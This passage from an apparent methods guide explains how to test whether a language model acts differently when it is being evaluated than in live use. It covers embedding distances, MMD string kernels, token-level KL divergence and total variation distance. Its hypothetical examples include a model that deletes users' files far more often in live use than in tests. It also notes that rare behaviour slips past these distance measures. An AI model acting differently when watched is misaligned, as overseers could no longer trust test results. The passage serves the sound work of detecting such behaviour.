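*Distribution-based perturbation analysis*, the test by Rauba and colleagues that illustrated permutation p-values earlier, reduces the embeddings to two sets of cosine similarities. One set contains the similarities between pairs of responses to the original prompt, and the other contains those between each original response and each response to the changed prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, the sets contain 190 and 400 similarities, respectively. The effect size is the JSD between the two sets, and a permutation test on the responses gives the p-value.

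The method can detect some differences that the distance between means can't. In the four-point example, similarities within A are either 1 or 0.28 and those across contexts are all 0.64, so the two sets of similarities have the same average but different distributions.

In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues expected the answer to a medical question to change under non-medical roles but not under medical ones. GPT-3.5 mostly fit this pattern. Its answers changed significantly for none of the four medical roles and for three of the four others. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for three medical roles and for none of the others. They conclude that smaller models are less robust, but with this many tests, some of the scattered results could be due to chance.

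The second case study used changes with a known correct effect. Changing a patient's name shouldn't alter a recommendation about heart disease, but changing the patient's diabetes status or cholesterol might have to. A good model should therefore produce significant differences for the medical changes only. Phi-3 did best if the user accepted a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. The third case study kept the prompt fixed and compared other models with GPT-4. Only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly from it.

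The appendix repeats the role experiment with other distances, which changes the conclusions considerably.

| Measure | Doctor | Comedian | Child | Roles with a significant change (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy distance, cosine | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 8 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2.72 | 4.36 | 4.57 | 3 |
| Euclidean distance | 31.95 | 54.99 | 57.03 | 3 |
| JSD | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2 |

Rauba and colleagues describe the significance results as comparatively consistent across distances, but the number of significant results ranges from two out of eight to all eight. The ranking of roles is more stable, with "comedian" and "child" having the largest values on every measure. A role instruction probably changes the responses at least slightly, so the energy distance may be more sensitive. It also separates the roles more clearly. The value for "comedian" is 11 times the value for "doctor"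 on energy distance, but only about 1.6 times on JSD.

The choice of embedding model can also change which effects are significant. With OpenAI's ada-002, three of the eight roles had a significant effect, but all eight did with each of three alternative models. A study should therefore choose its embedding model in advance and repeat the analysis with at least one other.

One problem with JSD is that it compares shares, while similarities are continuous numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst has to sort them into bins. Rauba and colleagues don't specify how. Suppose half the within-context similarities are 0.78 and half 0.82, and half the cross-context ones are 0.72 and half 0.76. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the JSD is 0. It is 0.22 nats with bins of width 0.1, 0.35 with width 0.05, and 0.69 (the maximum) with width 0.01. The permutation test stays valid if every shuffle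 uses the same bins, but its power depends on them, and the effect size means little unless the bins are reported. The difference between the average similarities (0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06) doesn't require binning.

The method also measures ordinary variation only in the original context, so swapping A and B can change the result. In the example with distances of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.30, cross-context pairs are on average 0.10 further apart than pairs from A but only 0.06 further apart than pairs from B. The energy distance of 0.16 is the sum of these two gaps. One gap can be zero even when the contexts differ. If the average distances were 0.30 within A, 0.14 within B and 0.30 across contexts, an analyst who used A as the baseline would find no difference, although the energy distance would still be 0.16. Running the analysis in both directions, or using all three sets of pairs, avoids this dependence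 on the choice of baseline.

With prompts of 800 and 900 tokens, none of the eight role instructions had a significant effect, so a one-line test label at the top of a long task might be equally hard to detect. The statistical test alone can't show whether a long prompt weakens the label's influence or makes the responses harder to tell apart.

### String kernels and Model Equality Testing

String kernels can also compare texts directly, without an embedding model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used them to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models were serving the published weights. They drew samples from the hosted model and from the published weights, and tested whether the MMD between the two sets was larger than chance would produce.

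They compared three kernels. The *one-hot* kernel is 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise. In principle it can detect any difference between the two distributions of responses, but a small sample of long responses may contain no identical pairs. The *all-substrings* kernel counts every sequence of tokens that two responses share, which is thorough but slow. The *Hamming* kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, after padding the shorter one with a special token.

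The Hamming MMD compares the share of responses that have each token at each position in the two samples, and sums the squared differences. It can therefore miss changes in which tokens occur together. It is also sensitive to alignment. For example, "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I can't help with that" have no word in the same position.

The Hamming kernel nevertheless worked best in Gao and colleagues' simulations, in which models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles with up to 50 tokens per response. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of a model, such as those with compressed (quantised) weights or a hidden watermark. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues also applied the test to 31 commercial services in summer 2024, and it flagged 11. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's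 version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights (0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test is still a common baseline. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), for example, uses it with the same numbers of prompts and responses.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the test less reliable. On smaller models with 8-bit weights, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate of false alarms. It worked better on larger models, but not if the provider sent only 20% of requests to the altered model. Mixing the two models' responses weakens the test because, if a share $\varepsilon$ of responses comes from a different distribution, the squared MMD is $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be if all of them did, or 4% of that value when the share is 20%.

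Cai and colleagues also report that the MMD between two copies of the same model can be quite large when different companies run them. Even at temperature 0, none of the outputs from commercial services exactly matched those from their own copies of two models on 100 queries. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, trace such differences to rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms. This order changes with the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. They cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different outputs to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature 0.

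### From comparing models to comparing contexts

MMD and the permutation test work on any two sets of responses, so they can compare one model in two contexts just as they compare two models. To compare models prompt by prompt, Gao and colleagues set the kernel to zero for responses to different prompts, and Hu and colleagues average the distance over prompts. A comparison of contexts can do the same by treating the two versions of an item as one prompt.

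The published power figures are for specific changes to a model's weights, so they don't apply to a change of context. A line about a test in the prompt might change the text far more than 8-bit weights do, or hardly at all. A pilot with the intended items and number of responses gives a better estimate of power.

The $\varepsilon^2$ rule also applies to contexts, so these distances are poor at detecting rare behaviour. If a test label changes one response in 100, the squared MMD is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the label changed every response in the same way. A rate difference falls only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so it is the better measure for a rare action that the experimenter can name in advance.

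Differences between serving systems are easier to avoid when comparing two contexts than when comparing two models, because the experimenter can send both contexts to the same service in alternating order. Any change in the software or its workload then affects both about equally. The sampling settings also need to match. In data from 41 models, Hu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted a model's responses by more than the average distance between two models of the same family.

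With enough data, the test will also detect unimportant differences. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings with the same meaning. They collected 168,700 responses to each wording. The model answered yes in 87.0% of responses to one and 94.8% of responses to the other, and the p-value was practically zero.

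### Responses that repeat the context

In a comparison between test and live use, a false alarm is most likely when the model remarks on the safety evaluation but still does exactly what it does in live use. The embedding reflects the topic of testing as well as the action, so the distance between responses can be large even when the actions are the same.

Even a small echo can have a large effect on the distance between the means, because it shifts every response the same way and so doesn't average out as ordinary differences between responses mostly do. Suppose deleting the remark from a response changes its vector by a cosine distance of 0.05. If the shift is identical for all responses in A, it can produce a squared distance between the means as large as 0.10, more than half of the 0.16 in the example.

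The experimenter can also measure the echo with the edited copies suggested earlier for testing a judge, which have remarks about the context deleted or added. If the distance falls a lot when it is recomputed from embeddings of the copies, the echo explains much of the difference. The same deletion rule should apply to both contexts, since responses in B may mention live users. Deleting text also shortens a response, so the experimenter should delete an unrelated sentence of similar length from another set of copies and see how much the distance changes.

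The distance with the echo still correctly measures how much the text changed, but the distance without it is more relevant to whether the model acts differently, so a study should report both.

### Length and style

Role instructions change the style of a response even if the advice stays the same. The two largest energy distances in Rauba and colleagues' table belong to "comedian" and "child", and one can't tell from the distance alone whether the medical content changed. When they replaced embeddings with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, the JSD for "nurse" rose from 0.20 to 0.40 and became significant. They advise against such scores because small changes in wording affect them strongly.

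Length can badly distort string kernels. Suppose responses are padded to 50 positions, those in A all have 10 tokens, those in B all have 50, and no two share a token at any position. Two responses from A still match in the 40 padded positions, while all other pairs match in none. Length alone then makes the squared MMD 0.8, as a share of all positions. For an MMD on the vectors of individual tokens, *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* notes that the sampling bias depends on response length, so unequal lengths could affect that comparison too.

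The simplest check is to compare the distributions of response length in the two contexts. If they differ, the analyst can group responses by length and compute the distance within each group. Cutting all responses to the same number of tokens also works, but it may remove the part where the model acts. To control for style, the analyst can have a language model that isn't given the context rewrite every response in a plain, uniform format before embedding. If the distance disappears, the difference was probably in presentation, provided the rewriting preserved the decisions, which needs to be checked by hand on a sample of the rewritten texts.

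Empty responses need separate treatment because their vectors have no meaning and vary with the embedding model. Hu and colleagues kept all 682 of their empty responses in the analysis, a small share of the 331,200 total. In Burnat and Davidson's pilot, however, about half of one model's responses to the more harmful tasks were empty. A context comparison should report the rate of empty responses and compute the distance with and without them.

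### Similar vectors for opposite actions

An embedding model may give nearly identical vectors to "I have deleted the backup files" and "I have not deleted the backup files", because they share their topic and almost all their words. However, the difference between them may be the only one that matters for a safety test.

For a yes-or-no action, we can calculate how strongly a change in its rate affects the distance. Let $c_1$ be the mean vector of the responses with the action and $c_0$ that of the responses without it. If both kinds of response look the same in the two contexts and only their shares differ, then

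$$\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 = (p_A - p_B)^2\,\|c_1 - c_0\|^2$$

In the running example, the refusal rates differ by 0.25. If the mean embeddings of refusals and other responses are fairly far apart, with a squared distance of 0.40, the energy distance is 0.025, about the size of the bias from self-comparisons with 20 responses per context. If the squared distance is only 0.02, the energy distance is about 0.001, and the 25-point difference in refusal rates would be almost undetectable.

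Before the study, the experimenter can test the embedding model on pairs of responses that describe opposite actions in nearly the same words, and on pairs that describe the same action in different words. If the distances within the opposite-action pairs aren't reliably larger than those within the same-action pairs, the embedding isn't suitable for detecting that action.

Embeddings are more informative when combined with labels. After a blind judge labels the responses, the analyst computes the energy distance between the two contexts separately for refusals and for compliant responses. If both distances are close to zero but the refusal rates differ, the context changed how often the model refuses, not how it words its answers. If the refusal rates are equal but the distances are large, the wording or content changed within each label, and someone needs to read the responses to find out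 how.

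## KL divergence from token probabilities

Labels and embeddings both simplify a response. An experimenter who can read the model's token probabilities can skip that step and estimate the KL divergence between the full output distributions in the two contexts.

### Scoring one response in two contexts

For one item, the procedure is:

1. Sample a response in context A.
2. Place the same tokens after context A's prompt and after context B's prompt, and run the model once on each. Each run gives the probability of every token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
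3. Add up the log probabilities in each context and subtract B's total from A's. The result is the response's log ratio.
4. Repeat this for $M$ responses and average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{p_A(y^{(m)})}{p_B(y^{(m)})}$$

In context B, the model only assigns probabilities to existing tokens and doesn't generate any. Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 in A, and 0.35, 0.90 and 0.90 in B. The log ratios are 0.54, 0 and 0.05. They sum to 0.59, so the response is about 1.8 times as probable in A as in B.

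*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) uses this recipe to compare a model with its deployed variant, on responses of up to 512 tokens. On-policy self-distillation, a training method, applies the same recipe to one model in two contexts. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) samples a model's answers to maths problems, scores them again with a reference solution in the prompt, and trains the model to reduce the difference between the two sets of scores. Several of the findings below come from work on this method.

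If the two prompts are identical, every log ratio is zero (apart from rounding errors), so this estimate doesn't have the upward bias of plug-in distances. But almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities slightly, so the true KL between two differently worded prompts is practically never zero, and we learn very little by testing whether it is.

### Direction and rare responses

The context that supplies the samples sets the direction of the divergence. Suppose a model deletes a user's files in 0.01% of test runs (context A) and 2% of live uses (context B), and its responses are otherwise the same. Then

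$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) = 0.9999\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.98} + 0.0001\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.02} \approx 0.020$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A) = 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 0.086$$

$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)$ is large when responses that are common in the test ($A$) are rare in live use ($B$). Deletions are almost absent from the test, so they add little to this value. $\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A)$ is large when live use produces responses that the test almost never shows, so it is more useful for finding behaviour that the test misses.

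This divergence is also harder to estimate. Of the responses sampled in live use, 98% have a log ratio of −0.02, and the other 2%, the deletions, have a log ratio of 5.3. A sample of 20 responses has a 67% chance of containing no deletions, which gives an estimate of −0.02, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. If one of the 20 is a deletion, the estimate is 0.25, nearly three times the true value.

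With long texts, one response can outweigh all the others. Suppose 19 of 20 test responses have a log ratio of 0.5. The last one contains a remark about the test, in words that are nearly impossible in live use, and has a log ratio of 40. The average is 2.5 nats, and 81% of it comes from that one response. Capping extreme log ratios would make the average more stable but would bias it. Reporting the median log ratio and the largest response's share of the total is more informative.

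Samples from one context can in principle be used to estimate the KL divergence in both directions. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) uses the fact that if $w$ is a response's probability in the other context divided by its probability in the sampled one, the average of $w \ln w$ over the sampled distribution is the KL divergence in the reverse direction. But in the deletion example, estimating $\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A)$ from test runs would depend on responses that occur once in 10,000 runs and have a $w \ln w$ of about 1,060, so it is far better to sample in both contexts.

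### The chain rule

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum over them. Averaging over responses gives the *chain rule*, which Price and colleagues cite as the main reason KL has remained the usual choice for comparing language models:

$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B) = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim A}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_A(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_B(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

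Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Each term compares the two next-token distributions after the same beginning and averages the result over beginnings sampled in A. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes that the identity also holds when the divergence is infinite.

For example, suppose the model refuses with probability 0.60 in A and 0.35 in B. If it refuses, it cites a policy with probability 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B. If it doesn't refuse, the rest of its response has the same distribution in both contexts. The first step has a KL of 0.129. The second has a KL of 0.223 after a refusal, which is weighted by 0.60 because 60% of A's responses are refusals. The total is $0.129 + 0.60 \times 0.223 = 0.263$, the same as the KL over the three complete outcomes.

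To calculate the KL over whole responses, the beginnings must be sampled from the first distribution in the KL. In the example, combining $\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)$ at each step with beginnings sampled in B gives $0.129 + 0.35 \times 0.223 = 0.207$, which matches the KL over whole responses in neither direction (0.263 and 0.194). *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out two training objectives that contain the same token-level KL but sample the response from different contexts. A mismatched combination can be sensible to minimise in training, but a study shouldn't report it as the KL between two contexts.

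### Computing each step exactly

The average of log ratios is a *Monte Carlo* estimator, meaning that it replaces an expected value with an average over random draws. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a *Rao–Blackwellised* estimator that makes fuller use of each response. At every position, it replaces the log ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary:

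$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_A(v \mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\ln\frac{p_A(v \mid y^{(m)}_{<t})}{p_B(v \mid y^{(m)}_{<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. It is never negative, so the estimate can't be negative. In the deletion example, if the choice depended on a single token that every response reaches, every live response would give exactly 0.086, including those without a deletion.

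*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) detects machine-written text by comparing a model's predictions with full and shortened contexts. It splits a token's log ratio into the exact KL at that step and a deviation that averages to zero over the model's own choice of token. The Monte Carlo estimator includes both parts, while the Rao–Blackwellised one drops the deviation. Dropping it can't increase the variance at a single step, because the deviation averages to zero after every prefix and so only adds noise.

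Amini and colleagues state the same guarantee for whole responses, but I think the theorem is too strong. The token chosen at one step affects the divergence at later steps, so the deviations can partly cancel variation that remains when each step is computed exactly. The proof omits this correlation between steps because it replaces independent responses, one for each step, with a single response.

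The Rao–Blackwellised estimator can have higher variance than the Monte Carlo estimator, as a two-step example shows. In A, the model starts with "Yes" or "No" with probability 0.5 each, while in B the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. After "Yes", A always continues with one particular word, which B uses only one time in nine. After "No", A and B always give the same continuation. Both of A's complete responses have probability 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, so every log ratio is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ and the Monte Carlo estimator has no variance. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator gives 2.71 for "Yes" and 0.51 for "No", which average to the correct value, but each estimate is off by 1.10.

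Such neat cancellation should be rare in practice, and the measurements favour the Rao–Blackwellised estimator. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews, trained it further to write positive ones, and estimated the KL between the new and old versions on 512 prompts. Both estimators averaged 6.76 nats, with these standard deviations:

| Responses per prompt | Monte Carlo | Rao–Blackwellised |
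|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, the exact steps cut the variance by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of responses would. The experiment compared two models on one kind of text, so the gain could be larger or smaller when comparing two contexts.

Amini and colleagues also tested a popular alternative by Schulman, which keeps every term non-negative by adding $p_B/p_A - 1$ to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero but becomes very large when a sampled response is much more probable under the second distribution. With one response per prompt, this estimator averaged 6.28 because of numerical problems, with a standard deviation of 2.54.

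Calculating the KL divergence exactly at each token doesn't help with response openings that never appear in the sample. If the model can delete files only after an unusual opening that occurs in 2% of live responses, most small samples will miss the difference.

The exact version takes little extra computing time, since the model calculates the whole next-token distribution anyway. But Zhao and colleagues point out that it can take much more memory. For a vocabulary as large as Qwen's, storing the full distributions for a 1,000-token response takes about 600 megabytes per context at 32-bit precision. Code can avoid most of this storage by computing the divergence one position at a time and keeping only the result.

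### Zero probabilities and rounding

Many systems sample with *top-k truncation*, which keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. If A's response contains a token that isn't among B's top $k$, the token's probability in B is zero and the log ratio is infinite, so a single such token makes the whole average infinite.

The KL estimate can be infinite even when the context doesn't change. Price and colleagues ran the same Qwen weights with the same prompt on two inference engines, keeping only the top 20 tokens at each position. In about 29% of the 500-token responses, one of the engines had cut off at least one token that appeared in the response. The share was 73% with the top 5 and 6% with the top 100. Changing the prompt would usually move the probabilities more than changing the engine, so infinite estimates should be even more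 common between prompts.

The simplest remedy is to sample and score without truncation, as *Integral Probability Boundaries* does. Every token then has a positive probability, so the log ratios are finite. However, the result describes the untruncated model, and a deployed system that truncates may behave differently.

Rounding and software differences limit how small an effect the method can measure. Wu and Xu sampled tokens from one engine at 16-bit precision and scored them with another at 32-bit precision, using the same weights and prompts. For 11.5% of the tokens, the ratio of the two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.05. If a study takes context A's probabilities from the sampling run and context B's from a separate scoring run, errors like these could look like an effect of context.

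Even within one engine, scoring can follow a different code path from generation. Price and colleagues found that the scoring function of the SGLang engine gave zero probability to at least one token in 37% of the responses the engine had just generated. They avoided the problem by *replaying* each response, forcing the engine to generate the given tokens one by one and recording their probabilities. The experimenter can check for the problem by scoring the responses generated in context A again in that context. The log ratio between the new and recorded probabilities should be close to zero.

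### Length

The total KL usually grows with the length of the response. If the KL is 0.01 nats at every token, the total is 1 nat for 100 tokens and 10 nats for 1,000. A model can therefore look more sensitive to context just because it writes longer answers.

Dividing the total KL by response length gives the average difference per token. Suppose the outputs in the two contexts differ only in the decision to refuse, which contributes 0.13 nats at the first token. The average is then 0.0013 nats per token for 100-token responses and 0.00013 for 1,000-token ones, although the context has the same effect on the decision. The average is better for measuring differences spread through the text, such as a change of style, and the total is better for measuring a single decision.

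How the analyst divides also matters. Zhao and colleagues divide each response's total by its own length before averaging, so every token in a short refusal counts for more than a token in a long answer. They mainly use exact KL values at each step, so their average can't be negative. With plain log ratios, it can be negative even with unlimited data. In the running example, the refusal rate is 0.35 in B and 0.60 in A. Suppose refusals have 10 tokens, other responses have 500, and only their frequencies differ. $\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A)$ is 0.127, but the average of the length-divided log ratios is

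$$0.35 \times \frac{-0.539}{10} + 0.65 \times \frac{0.486}{500} \approx -0.018$$

The negative log ratios all belong to short responses, so dividing each response's total log ratio by its length gives them far more weight. Dividing the average total log ratio by the average length avoids this. Limiting response length is harmless if the limit is the same in both contexts, but the result is then the KL for only the first part of the response, which can't exceed the full KL.

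### Where in the response the contexts differ

Plotting the exact KL at each position shows which tokens the context affects. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) does this for a model that reads images, comparing its predictions for the same text with and without extra visual context. The divergence was concentrated on numbers and words for places and objects, and was close to zero on function words.

A large divergence at a token doesn't necessarily reflect an important difference. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's predictions for its own maths answers with and without a correct solution in the prompt. The average size of the log ratio was 0.263 on style tokens, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but only 0.083 on numerals, operators and other mathematical symbols. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found the positions where two models disagreed most,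 then sampled 20 short continuations from each model to see what the disagreement was about. In one example, the models differed only in how many dollar signs they put around a formula. Sampling continuations from each context in the same way would help to interpret a large divergence between two contexts.

Some of the divergence comes from adding text of any kind. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) repeated the self-distillation method with a worked solution to a different problem in the scoring prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 28.5% to 55.8% with this solution, and to 45.0% with a solution to the same problem. These training results are indirect evidence, but they suggest that much of the useful difference between the contexts came from having any worked example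 in the prompt.

Pan and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the log ratio for an incorrect solution from the one for a correct solution, with identical text around both. The prompt without a solution cancels out, which leaves a comparison between two prompts of the same form. A context pair can have the same advantage if, instead of only one version having an added line, both include a similar line that identifies the context as a test in one and live use in the other.

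KL can be low late in a response even when the two contexts lead to different endings. Once a response starts with "I can't help with that", the rest of the refusal is probably about equally likely in both contexts, so KL may peak at the start and be close to zero afterwards. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why training on longer responses didn't consistently help. They suggest that later tokens become easier to predict from the text before them.

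The same pattern makes the median over positions a risky summary. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) scores fixed texts as if they came from the user, the assistant or the system, and takes the median KL over the positions in each text. The median keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating, which suits that comparison. But if a test label changed only the decision to refuse, the median would be close to zero.

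### KL over a few answer options

KL is much easier to compute when the model has to choose from a short list of answers. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, for example, each KL requires only the probability of a feminine pronoun in each context. When token probabilities are available and each answer is a single token, one run per context gives the exact probabilities without sampling noise, so even small shifts are detectable.

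The result doesn't measure differences in the rest of the text. If a model chose option (a) 70% of the time in both contexts but added a warning only in the test, the KL over the options would be zero.

Rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1 can hide an even larger effect. Suppose options (a) and (b) each have a probability of 0.45 in context A and 0.05 in context B, where the model usually declines to choose. After rescaling, each option has a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, so the KL is again zero. Adding a category for "anything else" solves this.

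### Access and hidden reasoning

The method requires the model's probabilities for tokens the experimenter supplies, after a prompt the experimenter chooses. Models with open weights provide these probabilities, but closed models often don't. Pan and colleagues note that without them, a closed model can't be used as a teacher in most methods that train one model to match another's token probabilities. If an interface returns probabilities only for the tokens it generates, the experimenter can get the probabilities of responses generated in context A under A, but not under context B.

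Estimating the missing probabilities by repeated sampling is rarely practical. In Price and colleagues' data, the least probable token in a typical 500-token response had a probability of about 0.0008. Estimating it would take more than 1,000 samples at that position alone, and the experimenter wouldn't know in advance which positions needed so many.

Reasoning models create a further obstacle because they write out their reasoning before the final answer, and providers may hide it. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a sum over every possible reasoning text $z$:

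$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

The visible tokens alone don't give this probability. Scoring the answer directly after the prompt gives its probability when the model skips the reasoning, which can be quite different. Scoring it in context B after the reasoning from context A can miss a difference between the contexts. If the reasoning ends with "so I should refuse", a refusal is almost certain to follow in both contexts, so the log ratio is close to zero even if context B would rarely have produced that reasoning.

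With open weights, the experimenter can instead compute the KL over the reasoning and answer together. By the data-processing inequality, this is an upper bound on the KL over answers alone, but it can be very loose. If the reasoning mentions a test 90% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B but the answers have the same distribution, the combined KL is at least 1.76 nats, while the KL over answers is zero.

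The experimenter can also sample many reasoning texts in each context and average the probability that the model assigns to the answer after each one. Suppose this probability is 0.9 after one of 20 reasoning texts and 0.001 after the other 19. The average is 0.046, but without that one text it would be 0.001, which changes the log ratio by 3.8 nats. This method works better for short answers, because the exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability after nearly every reasoning text, which makes the estimate too noisy to use. If the reasoning is hidden, the experimenter can use only measures based on the visible responses, such as labels, judge scores and embeddings.

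## Total variation distance and classifiers that guess the context

If the total variation distance (TV) between the output distributions in two contexts is 0.02, no behaviour can be more than 2 percentage points more common in one context than in the other. This applies to refusals, file deletions and behaviours that nobody thought to label. TV never exceeds 1, while a single truncated token can make the sequence-level KL infinite. But a TV of 0.02 is weak reassurance about rare harms, because a behaviour that never occurs in tests could occur in 2% of live uses, or 20,000 times in a million.

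Price and colleagues mention that $\mathrm{TV}$ is also the smallest share of pairs in which the responses differ, over all ways of pairing draws from the two contexts. In the one-token example of coupled sampling, the outputs differed in 25% of pairs, and no other pairing could have lowered that share.

### Estimating TV from token probabilities

Both distributions add up to 1, so the total amount by which A's probabilities exceed B's equals the total amount by which B's exceed A's. TV is half the sum of all the absolute differences, and therefore equals either total. Writing A's excess as an average over responses sampled in A gives

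$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B) = \sum_y \max\big(0,\,p_A(y)-p_B(y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim A}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{p_B(y)}{p_A(y)}\right)\right]$$

The experimenter samples responses in context A and scores each one in both contexts, as for KL, but averages this expression instead of the log ratio. In the running example, each refusal contributes $1 - 0.35/0.60 = 0.417$. Compliant answers and questions contribute 0 because they are more probable in B. Refusals make up 60% of A's responses, so the average is 0.25.

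Each response contributes between 0 and 1, so one odd response can't dominate the result. In the earlier example with 19 log ratios of 0.5 and one of 40, the outlier made up 81% of the KL estimate. The TV estimate for the same 20 responses is 0.42, and the outlier makes up 12% of it. A response containing a token that B's truncation rules out contributes exactly 1.

The fixed range also gives a simple sample size. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true TV with probability $1-\delta$, Price and colleagues need

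$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

responses. For an error of 0.05 with 95% probability, that is 738, whatever the length of the responses or the size of the vocabulary. With exact probabilities the estimate has no upward bias, unlike a plug-in TV from label counts, so a study of many items doesn't need 738 responses for each. One response to each of 738 items gives the average TV over those items with the same precision.

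TV is symmetric, but the precision of an estimate can depend on which context we sample from. The model that deletes files in 0.01% of test runs and 2% of live uses has a true TV of 0.0199. A sample of 20 live responses often contains no deletions, and the estimate is then 0. But nearly every test response contributes 0.0199, because its probability is 2% lower in live use. From the test samples we can therefore tell that some responses are more common in live use, but not which ones. Price and colleagues sample from both contexts and average the two estimates.

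### Query costs

The work needed to estimate TV depends mainly on what the model's interface returns. Price and colleagues measure this work in *queries*, each of which submits the beginning of a text and gets back information about the next token. The interface may return the probabilities of all possible next tokens, a noisy version of those probabilities, or just one token drawn at random.

| What a query returns | Order of queries needed | Example |
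|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | 236,000 |
| One sampled token | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ | 2 billion |

Here $n$ is the response length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error in TV. $K$ is the largest number of possible next tokens after any beginning of a response, which is about 20 if the system keeps only the top 20. The noise level $\sigma$ is the typical relative error of a returned probability. The example uses $n = 500$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $K = 20$ and $\sigma = 0.019$. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they give only rough sizes.

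With exact probabilities, the analyst needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ responses of $n$ tokens each. With sampled tokens, the analyst has to estimate each token's probability by drawing repeatedly at its position. The errors multiply along the response, so each of the $n$ positions needs on the order of $nK$ draws. Price and colleagues limit the total number of draws by scoring most responses roughly and only a few precisely. The best earlier method needed about $n^3m/\varepsilon^5$ queries, where $m$ is the size of the whole vocabulary.

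They also prove that no method can improve on $n/\varepsilon^2$ by more than a constant factor when probabilities are available. For sampled tokens, the proven minimum is about $nK/\varepsilon^2$, so a method faster by a factor of $n$ might still exist. On an artificial problem with a known TV of 0.388, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities.

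### The self-noise floor

Because TV is unsigned, rounding differences between a server's two scorings of the same text inflate the estimate. Suppose each token's probability has an independent random error of 1%. The log ratio between two scorings of the same 500-token response then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the estimated TV between the model and itself is about 0.1, although the true value is 0.

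Price and colleagues call the estimated TV between a system and an independent copy of itself the *self-noise floor*. Scoring each response several times and averaging the probabilities lowers the floor without removing real differences. They demonstrated this on attention backends, which are interchangeable routines for one part of a model's computation. The software's automatic setting was using the cuDNN routine, so the estimated TV between the two kept falling with more repeats, in line with the floor. For two routines that really differed, the estimate levelled off above zero.

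A context comparison can include the same check. The experimenter scores A's responses twice under A's prompt, treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different contexts, and reports the resulting TV beside the A–B value. But repetition removes only random errors. When Price and colleagues used one engine's built-in scoring function instead of replaying the responses, the bias was almost identical on every repeat.

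### Two engines serving one model

In their truncation example, Price and colleagues compared two engines, vLLM and SGLang, running the same Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each engine generated 512 responses of 500 tokens to a request for a story about a robot learning to paint. The estimated TV was 0.586, and about half of it came from the 29% of responses with a truncated token.

The value changed considerably with the measurement conditions:

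| Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Story prompt, top 20 tokens | 0.586 |
| Top 5 tokens | 0.86 |
| Top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| Coding prompt | 0.37 |
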